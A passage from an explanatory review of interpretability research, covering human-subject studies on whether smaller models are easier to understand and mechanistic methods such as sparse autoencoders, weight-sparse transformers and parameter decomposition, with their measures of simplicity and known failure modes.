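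A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave almost the same results. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and visible coefficients no longer did any harm. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, so in a fourth experiment they warned half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the bad prediction, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

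This is good evidence that the harm comes from divided attention, which a designer can address. The evidence about model size is narrower, because it covers only laypeople, one kind of model and one subject. People with the two-feature model also knew six facts that the model ignored, and may have thought it crude. Within those limits, a small model with visible workings was clearly easier to predict, but people did not make better estimates with it than with a larger model whose workings were hidden.

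### Which kinds of length slow people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) lengthened explanations in several ways and timed the readers. The explanations were decision sets (lists of if-then rules) about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so readers could not rely on prior knowledge. Readers had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether changing one observation would change that answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and never took more than five minutes over an answer.

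| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in the "then" part of each line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had a significant effect in both settings. Extra lines and extra terms had significant effects in only one setting after correction for the number of tests, and repetition had no significant effect in either. None of the additions changed accuracy significantly. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up in the response times.

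A "concept" here is a combination of conditions that several lines rely on. Each one added as much time as five or six extra lines, partly because the experiment's design let readers skip lines that didn't apply to the alien in question but made them work through every concept to reach the answer. The times therefore seem to reflect the number of steps a reader has to take more than the amount of text.

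Naming the concepts slowed readers further. Some explanations defined each combination once and then referred to it by name, while others wrote it out wherever it occurred. Readers were 8 seconds faster with the written-out version in the food setting and 13 seconds faster in the medicine setting. A compressor such as gzip replaces repeated text with pointers, which shorten the file but would force a human reader to look things up.

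### Trees and weights of similar size

A decision tree and a linear model can have about the same number of parts but be very different to read. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two in a study of 340 people, *Rules or Weights?*. They trained small neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes for each. They approximated each network with a decision tree and with a set of linear weights. Each person saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of both, and tried to predict the network's answers, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory.

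The researchers chose examples on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed the explanation perfectly would score 90% and someone who guessed would score 50%. On mushrooms, with the explanation visible, people scored 78.7% with the tree and 65.6% with the weights. On wine, from memory, they scored 63.9% with the tree and 72.3% with the weights. On both datasets, people with the tree did significantly better when they could see it than when they relied on memory, which suggests that trees are harder to remember than weights.

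Counterfactual tasks, in which people had to change one attribute so that the network would change its answer, were harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with the tree. On mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

The better form therefore depended on the data and the task. The wine attributes had a more nearly linear relation to quality, which suits weights, while the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, which could have affected the comparison, but size had no significant effect elsewhere in the study. The smaller explanations were either trees of depth 2, with at most three decisions, or sets of three weights. The larger ones were either trees of depth 3, with at most seven decisions, or sets of six weights. Six weights were no harder than three, perhaps because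 readers attended only to the largest ones.

Earlier comparisons disagreed about which form is better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues review some experiments in which rules helped people more and others in which weights did. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 credit-scoring study in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other classifiers. If results depend on the data and the task, that would explain much of this disagreement.

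### Feeling that one understands

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured both how well people understood a model and how easy they found it to understand. They started with a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features, each raised to a fitted power. They cut it to seven features, then rewrote it in three more readable forms: a sentence listing which features should be high and which low, a scorecard that gives points for each condition a loan meets, and a tally that flags a loan if at least six of the seven conditions hold.

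They showed all four versions, and four versions of a fraud model, to 36 people, most of whom worked in finance or AI research. For every form, including the formula, 92–100% of answers about how a given condition affected the prediction were correct. People still rated all three rewritten forms as easier to understand than the formula. In this study, rewriting changed how easy people found the model much more than how accurately they answered. However, the comprehension question was easy, and a harder one might have shown differences between the forms.

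The rewriting also changed the model. The table gives averages over five fits to the loan data.

| Form | Agreement with the ranking of loans by the full formula (1 = identical) | Score for predicting defaults (about 0.10 by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 1.00 | 0.886 |
| Formula after pruning | 0.85 | 0.885 |
| Sentence | 0.57 | 0.642 |
| Scorecard | 0.21 | 0.329 |
| Tally | 0.20 | 0.300 |

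Someone who finds the tally easy has understood a different and much worse model than the full formula. If a lender uses the tally to make decisions, that person at least understands how the lender decides. If the lender uses the formula but shows people the tally, their feeling of understanding will be mostly false. How much predictive performance is lost by simplifying depends on the data, however. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the sentence form predicted as well as the full formula, with scores of 0.381 and 0.380, although the two ranked customers somewhat differently.

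Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a smaller gap between feeling and behaviour. In their first experiment, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment. In Lage and colleagues' study, ratings of difficulty mostly tracked response times, so feelings can be informative. But participants had a reason to like quick questions, because finishing sooner raised their rate of pay.

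Experts can also misjudge their own understanding. Dubova and colleagues cite an experiment by Soyer and Hogarth (2012) in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression with a single variable and did not notice that they had misunderstood it. Even a model about as small as a model can be is open to misreading. Suppose an outcome rises by 2 on average for each extra unit of the input, and individual outcomes vary around the line with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation is normally distributed, a case with one more unit than another will have the higher outcome only about 56% of the time. A reader who sees only a reliable slope of 2 could easily expect a much higher percentage.

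*Unifying VXAI* cites evidence that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. A rise in trust or satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a simpler model has improved understanding.

### What a count of parts leaves out

Dubova and colleagues argue that parsimony by components is an unreliable guide to intrinsic interpretability, and give examples in both directions. One is the nonlinear formula whose single parameter can fit anything, so the parameter's value is almost impossible to interpret. In the three-value example of Boué's method, nobody could see by looking at α that lowering it by less than 0.00001 changes the third value from 0.6875 to 0.1875 and leaves the first two unchanged.

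Conversely, a large model may be easy to follow if only a few of its parameters matter for any one input. A decision tree of depth six can contain 63 decisions, but a reader has to follow at most six of them to understand a particular prediction. A regression with ten variables is smaller, but all ten affect every prediction. Dubova and colleagues offer their cases as arguments, not as experiments on readers. Experiments that do test readers provide some evidence about what a count misses, but the evidence is stronger for some factors than for others.

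The number and difficulty of the steps a reader has to carry out have the best evidence as predictors of understanding. This evidence includes the response times in Lage and colleagues' study and the errors people made with eight visible coefficients. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a simulation of their readers that closely reproduced the accuracy of the different groups. Simulated readers who estimated the weighted sum in their heads scored 62.7% on the mushroom data, where the numbers were small, and 48.1% on the wine data, where they were large. Those who looked at which attributes contributed most scored 73.3% on the wine data. Two linear models with the same number of weights can therefore differ in difficulty because of the size of the numbers.

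**Linear or monotone form.** A feature has a monotone effect if increasing it always pushes the output in the same direction. The pruned loan formula is hard to calculate in one's head, but each feature has a monotone effect, and the sign of its exponent gives the direction. This is probably why people answered questions about direction correctly even with the formula in front of them. The study had no non-monotone formula for comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of monotonicity. The wine results are more direct evidence that a linear form helps when the data are close to linear.

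**Meaningful variables.** Lumadjeng and colleagues pruned a model of credit-card fraud to three features but did not test it on people. The dataset contains anonymous mixtures of the original variables, so a reader cannot learn what fraud looks like from a rule about those three features. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people simulate a program faster. It may also matter whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction as people expect. The eight-feature apartment model lowers its predicted price for each additional room, to correct for overlap with the other features, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this confused people.

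**Modularity.** Dubova and colleagues describe a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons. It is hard to interpret neuron by neuron but informative at the level of brain areas, because a neuron's area determines how it learns. This example comes from scientific practice, and no comparison of readers supports it. Lage and colleagues' readers responded more slowly to named concepts, which is a reason for caution, since dividing a model into parts gives readers more to keep track of. Modules probably help most when readers can ignore what is inside them, but the readers in that study had to use every concept they met.

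Lumadjeng and colleagues' respondents included 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers without one. When asked which form they would use, the finance group chose the sentence in 57% of cases, while the AI researchers chose it in 18% and the scorecard or the tally in 72%. These are preferences in a very small sample, but they show that a single ranking of the forms would not suit both groups. Experiments on understanding usually exclude the reader's knowledge on purpose, as with the imaginary aliens, so they may overstate how much size matters to a specialist who already knows most of the parts.

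### When a smaller model teaches less about the world

So far we have considered whether people can follow a model. Making a model easier to follow can worsen its external interpretability, which is what people can learn from the model about the world. The regression of LEGO prices on the minimum age printed on the box was one example.

Invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that a set's price in dollars is

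$$\text{price}=10+0.10\times\text{pieces}-2\times\text{age}.$$

Among sets with the same number of pieces, each extra year of age lowers the price by $2. But sets for older children tend to have more pieces. If they have an average of 50 more pieces per year of age, a regression of price on age alone gives a slope of

$$-2+0.10\times 50=+3.$$

If sets have 20 more pieces per year of age, the slope is zero, and if they have 10 more, it is −1. The smaller model has no term for pieces, so its coefficient for age also includes their effect. Deleting pieces from the model can therefore make that coefficient positive, zero or negative, even though LEGO's pricing has not changed.

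The smaller model's slope of +3 is still the right one for a parent who knows only a child's age and wants to guess what a set will cost. But someone who asks whether a higher age label makes a set more expensive when the number of pieces stays the same needs the slope of −2. A reader of the smaller model may take +3 as the answer to this second question, and the model's simplicity makes that mistake easier.

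Leaving out curvature can mislead in a similar way. Lin and colleagues point out that the coefficients of the best linear approximation can change with the distribution of the inputs. The best straight line through y = x² has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A researcher with data from only one of these ranges could wrongly conclude that the slope is the same everywhere. Adding a squared term would make the model larger, but the fitted equation would be the same in both ranges.

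Asking people to simulate a model cannot reveal these problems. A reader could predict every output of the age-only regression and still be wrong about why some LEGO sets cost more than others. Of the experiments described here, the apartment studies came closest to testing knowledge of the world, because they compared people's estimates with real sale prices. But people could still make good estimates by copying the model's prediction.

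### Size as a stand-in for interpretability

Many evaluations still report a model's size without testing whether people understand it. Billa and colleagues say they counted parts in their benchmark because human judgements are subjective and they wanted a consistent comparison across hundreds of datasets. They sensibly decline to use these counts to compare different kinds of model.

Researchers' cut-offs are harder to defend. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) follows earlier work in limiting its trees to a depth of six to keep them interpretable. Each decision in these trees can depend on a curve instead of a single threshold. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested ordinary trees of depth two and three, and people who could see them scored 75–79%, where perfect reading would have given 90%. These results don't support a limit of six, but they don't show that six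 is too deep either, because the smaller and larger explanations did not differ significantly.

Some theorists measure computing time instead of human effort. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) analyzes how hard it is for a computer to find standard kinds of explanation for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Using fewer models makes this easier for ensembles of decision trees. For ensembles of linear models, the problem is intractable even with two models, unless the models are small. These results show that the computational benefit of using fewer models depends on the type of model, but they don't show which ensemble a person would find easier to understand.

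A better practice is to report size together with faithfulness. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares ways of replacing a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with something smaller. It counts the decisions in each replacement and measures how far the replacement's predictions and choice of variables differ from the forest's. A reader can then see what was lost in making the model smaller, but not whether anyone understands the result. *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts the automatic measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, lists parsimony as one of seven criteria.

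There is less evidence for symmetry and description length than for size. None of the user experiments described here set out to vary either property in a fitted model, and such direct tests seem to be scarce. Gambhir and colleagues draw an analogy between interpretability and description length but do not test it on readers. The experiments on small logical rules are closer to a test, but participants had to discover a rule from examples rather than read a fitted model.

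The loan study contains a pair of models that could be used for such a test. The tally and the scorecard have the same seven conditions. The tally gives the same answer if any of the conditions trade places, so all 5,040 reorderings are symmetries. The scorecard gives 5 points for two of the conditions, 2 points for another two and 1 point for the other three, so only 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 reorderings leave its answers unchanged. It also takes longer to describe, because a reader needs the points as well as the conditions. Lumadjeng and colleagues combined the two forms when they summarised people's preferences, and their comprehension question did not ask anyone to work out a score. An experiment that asked people to predict the answers of both models would vary symmetry and description length while keeping the number of parts fixed, but separating the effects of symmetry and description length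 would take a further comparison.

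## Choosing what to minimise when taking a network apart

A person can read all seven conditions of the loan tally in a minute, but nobody can read the millions or billions of weights in a language model that way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such a network by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce its outputs. A network can be divided into parts in endlessly many ways, so they pick a quantity and look for the division that minimises it while still reproducing what the network does.

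| Method | Quantity it keeps small |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary entries active for each input |
| Minimum description length (MDL) for explanations | Bits needed to send the active entries and the dictionary |
| Weight-sparse training | Non-zero weights |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the weights that each input needs |
| Compositional interpretability | Bits for the parts and their connections, plus the cost of explaining the parts |

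Each quantity is a measure of simplicity, and the choice affects which parts the researchers find.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In the small version of GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers. Most of these numbers have no clear meaning on their own, because the same number may be high for several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap, so the network can represent far more than 768 concepts as long as only a few are present at once.

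A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

1. An encoder multiplies the activations x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. This gives a list z with one number for each entry in a dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has numbers, and nearly all the numbers in z should be zero.
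2. A decoder has a fixed direction d_j for each entry j. It multiplies each direction by the corresponding number in z and adds up the results, plus a bias, to get an approximation x̂ of the original activations.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

Researchers then look at the texts for which an entry is active and try to give it a label, such as "legal terminology".

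The first term of the loss measures accuracy. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths of the active entries. This sum is used instead of the number of active entries, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. Some newer versions limit the number directly by keeping only the k strongest entries. None of these versions penalises large dictionaries or entries that are hard to understand. The penalty therefore measures parsimony by the components used on each input.

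### Splitting and absorption

Because extra entries add nothing to the penalty, a larger dictionary can lower it by replacing a general entry with several specific ones. Splitting an entry for mathematics into entries for algebra and geometry could be useful. But other dictionaries have dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts, from which a reader learns little.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more misleading kind of splitting. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, one entry seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active for most tokens that start with S, but not for "short". A second entry, for variants of "short", included a small component of the "starts with S" direction and was active about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of that direction. Switching off this second entry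 made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed that component from the entry, switching it off had no significant effect.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing the token "short" with both entries takes a strength of 1 on each, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A single entry that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same activations at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single entry, and the "starts with S" entry stays inactive on "short", although its label suggests it should activate.

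Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept occurs only together with another. They also produced it in an artificial example with four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when the researchers made one occur only with another, absorption appeared in those two and not in the others. This is strong evidence that the sparsity penalty causes absorption. The researchers also found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. An engineer who used an entry labelled "deception" to monitor a model could therefore miss some cases for no visible reason.

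### Different dictionaries from repeated runs

If an autoencoder found the network's true parts, training it again from a different random start should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Meta's open language model Llama 3 8B. In a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, only 30% were shared across runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

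Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and checked how often an entry from one run had a close match in another. Most entries appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were near the average of about 75%. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

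The unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and each training run may produce a different pair. This is a particular problem for concepts that occupy a plane or a curve instead of a single direction. For these concepts, several solutions satisfy the sparsity penalty almost equally well, so one run isn't enough to show that its axes are the network's own.

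### Readable features from random networks

A stronger test is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Pythia language models. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and spread, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A large language model labelled 100 entries per autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the entry.

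For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained weights had a clearer advantage. A control that replaced each input token with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

The labels for the random networks may still be correct. Text has a sparse structure, since any particular word is usually absent, and a random network can pass this structure on. The entries that Heap and colleagues found in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and unlike entries in trained networks, they did not become more abstract in later layers. A good label is therefore evidence that an entry responds to something in the text, but only weak evidence that the network learned to compute it.

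Korznikov and colleagues generated their own activations, so they could check whether autoencoders found the right directions. They combined 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. In an easier version, with all the directions equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Accurate reconstruction from a few active dictionary entries therefore doesn't show that those entries match the true directions.

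In a second test, on real language models, they fixed either the dictionary's directions or the encoder at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. However, the directions in the last baseline only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could still determine up to 36% of their squared length. The results give more reason to doubt the usual scores than to dismiss every entry in a trained dictionary.

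### Charging for the dictionary

A natural correction is to charge for everything that a reader would need in order to use the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. One person sends another the active entries for each token, and sends the decoder once, so that the second person can rebuild the activations to within an agreed error. If L₀ entries are active, each strength takes B bits and the dictionary has D entries, the cost per token is at most about

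$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify which entry is active. For GPT-2, with 7 bits per number, the formula gives the following values.

| Method of sending the activations | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations, with no dictionary | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| An autoencoder with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
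| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The autoencoder still needs the fewest bits of the three. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance and correcting the remaining error would take more bits.

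The decoder also adds to the description length. It contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the total saving exceeds the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens. For a long text, the number of bits per token matters more. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active entry, so it is worthwhile for GPT-2 only if the number of active entries falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. Under the sparsity penalty alone, any fall would be enough.

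The same accounting gives a rule for splitting. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can represent them with one entry each, or with three entries that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. This table gives the bits needed to state which entries are active.

| How often A and B occur together | Active entries per input, two-entry version | Active entries per input, three-entry version | Bits, two-entry version | Bits, three-entry version |
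|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as chance predicts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The three-entry version always has fewer active entries, so minimising the number of active entries always leads to splitting, whereas minimising description length does so only when the combination is common enough to justify its own entry.

Minimising bits and minimising active entries can also favour different codes when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits per input. Encoding whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.569 bits. The second code has more active entries, 0.15 per input instead of 0.10, so a sparsity penalty would favour the first. The saving in bits is tiny, but the second code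 keeps "animal" as a single concept with no exceptions, which absorption would prevent. An ordinary autoencoder can't use such a code without changes to its design.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their rule on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The very sparse autoencoders had dictionary entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the least sparse had small fragments or points. The autoencoder with the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes, which many digits could share. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the entries by eye. Including the dictionary in the description length also can't solve the problem that random networks' activations have sparse and fairly accurate descriptions too.

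### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be sparse, rather than look for a sparse description of an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

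To test the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, made up of internal units (*nodes*) and the non-zero weights between them (*edges*), that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

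The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two numbers, one that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which gives the correct closing mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this the researchers correctly predicted two mistakes. A long list can dilute the average, so that the model closes a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can raise the average, so that the model closes a flat list with too many. Dilution also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake is much better evidence of understanding than a small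 edge count, because someone could count the edges without knowing what they do.

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense one's ability, both in training and in use. They do not expect the method to produce leading models.

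Counting non-zero weights also leaves out the bits needed to record their positions, about 11.4 per weight when one in 1,000 is non-zero. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has more possible positions for them, so it takes more bits to describe, although Gao and colleagues found such models easier to interpret. The count of non-zero weights and the description length therefore rank the models differently, and neither exactly matches the size of the circuits.

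Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds broader evidence, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights are interpretable one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

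### Taking the weights themselves apart

A weight-sparse transformer is a new network, so explaining it doesn't automatically explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to link sparse models to dense ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart an existing network. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. In the test model, each subcomponent of a matrix with about 2.4 million weights takes only 3,840 numbers to specify.

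The method has four requirements.

- **Faithfulness to the parameters:** the pieces add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- **Faithfulness to the mechanism:** the output stays the same when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed in any combination.
- **Simplicity:** each piece does as little as possible.

The third requirement separates this method from a search for a small set of parts that happens to work. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one does, so the method has to count both as important. Without this rule, someone could invent a separate piece for each training example that gives the right output for that example alone. Every input would then need only one piece, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that wouldn't show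 how the network works.

Thousands of pieces have too many combinations to test them all, so during training the researchers try some at random and use an optimiser to look for the most damaging ones. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each input. Other terms in the loss keep the number of important pieces low and discourage pieces from being important on many inputs.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It had 38,912 subcomponents available, used about 10,000 of them, and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. With all the subcomponents switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. The short description therefore keeps much of the model's behaviour, but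 its predictions are considerably worse.

The researchers compared parameter decomposition with transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider network that has only a few active entries. Parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts under each method's standard training objective. That advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, although parameter decomposition was less sensitive to the choice of objective. In another test, a language model had to identify the one text in a set that did not activate a given part. Subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder entries once the researchers ignored those of slight importance.

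The evidence on splitting is clearer. When the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above), whereas the number of transcoder entries in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. The stable subcomponent count is what we would expect from the third requirement, because redundant specialised pieces would interfere with the output whenever they were left switched on.

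However, the decomposition doesn't fully meet that requirement. The researchers tested how far an optimiser could change the model's predictions by altering only pieces that were supposed to be unimportant. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps of the attack | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
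| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the altered model's predictions are much worse than blind guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is not the goal, since an optimiser can combine tiny random effects that would never matter in practice. They think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough. The robustness requirement was meant to ensure that explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the whole model, and it's uncertain whether they will until someone works out how much robustness that takes.

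Bushnaq and colleagues' more basic reservation is that what they minimise is "merely a proxy measure". A short description of the weights that an input uses is not a short description of what the network computes with them. Simple pieces could interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear steps. A single piece may also be less simple than it looks, since some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along their direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The researchers know of no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is and describe finding one as an open problem.

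### The cost of explaining the parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* puts the missing cost into the formula. It describes a network as a diagram of parts and connections, together with the function that each part computes. The total to minimise is

$$\underbrace{L(\text{diagram})+\sum_{\text{parts}}L(\text{function of the part})}_{\text{representation}}\;+\;\underbrace{L(\text{explaining those functions to a person})}_{\text{interpretation}}.$$

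An explanation must also be consistent. If we explain each part and combine the explanations, the result must agree with an explanation of what the parts compute.

A small example in the paper is a linear classifier that scores two animals and two colours from 64 features. The code uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection.

| Description | Diagram | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
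| One block from all inputs to all outputs | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with the colour part also reading the animal pathway | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| The same parts without that link | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

Removing the link is legitimate only if it doesn't affect the output. The removal saves 80 bits, so the last description takes fewer bits in total than the second unless its parts take at least 80 more bits to explain. Here they are, if anything, easier to explain, because colour no longer depends on the animal pathway. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, compression improves an explanation exactly when it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation.

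Nobody can calculate the interpretation cost, which depends on the reader. The paper's code gives shorter descriptions to supposedly interpretable representations. If it ranks representations correctly, compression is guaranteed to satisfy the criterion, but only evidence about readers can show whether the ranking is correct.

Explanatory optimism is the conjecture that most important behaviour of an intelligence is understandable to humans, provided that the intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge within some class of complexity. It rests on the idea that a capable network succeeds by exploiting regularities in its task, and that people often understand the task through the same regularities. The terms "most", "important" and "some class" make the conjecture hard to refute. A network could satisfy it and still have a few incomprehensible behaviours that matter a great deal to its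 users.

A failed search for a better compression is weak evidence that a model has no simpler interpretation, although the paper suggests it would reveal this. As with any estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the method may have missed a shorter description. Gao and colleagues take seriously the possibility that more capable language models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their successes with brackets and quotation marks are only weak evidence against this, because programmers had already written down the rules for both.

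### When compression helps understanding

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain why understanding and compression should often go together. On their account, understanding a subject means having a predictive mental model of how its parts are related. A person doesn't need to store separately what they can predict, so understanding makes compression possible. But this argument gives no reason to think that every compressed description provides understanding.

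Queloz and Beckmann also argue that human understanding is especially simple because people have to demonstrate it to others and pass it on. A network normally has to do neither during training. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a network could predict very well without relying on principles short enough to teach, which is a reason to doubt explanatory optimism.

Compression is most likely to help when a reader can understand the parts one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues make this a separate requirement called independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several active features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could learn the meaning of every combination. A compressed file can fail this requirement however short it is, because a byte whose meaning depends on the bytes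 before it can't be explained on its own.

The parts must also mean something to the reader. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, define how compositional a network's representation is by comparing two description lengths. The first is the length of the shortest description of the whole representation, Z. The second is the length of its description once someone has supplied a list of symbols, W, for each input:

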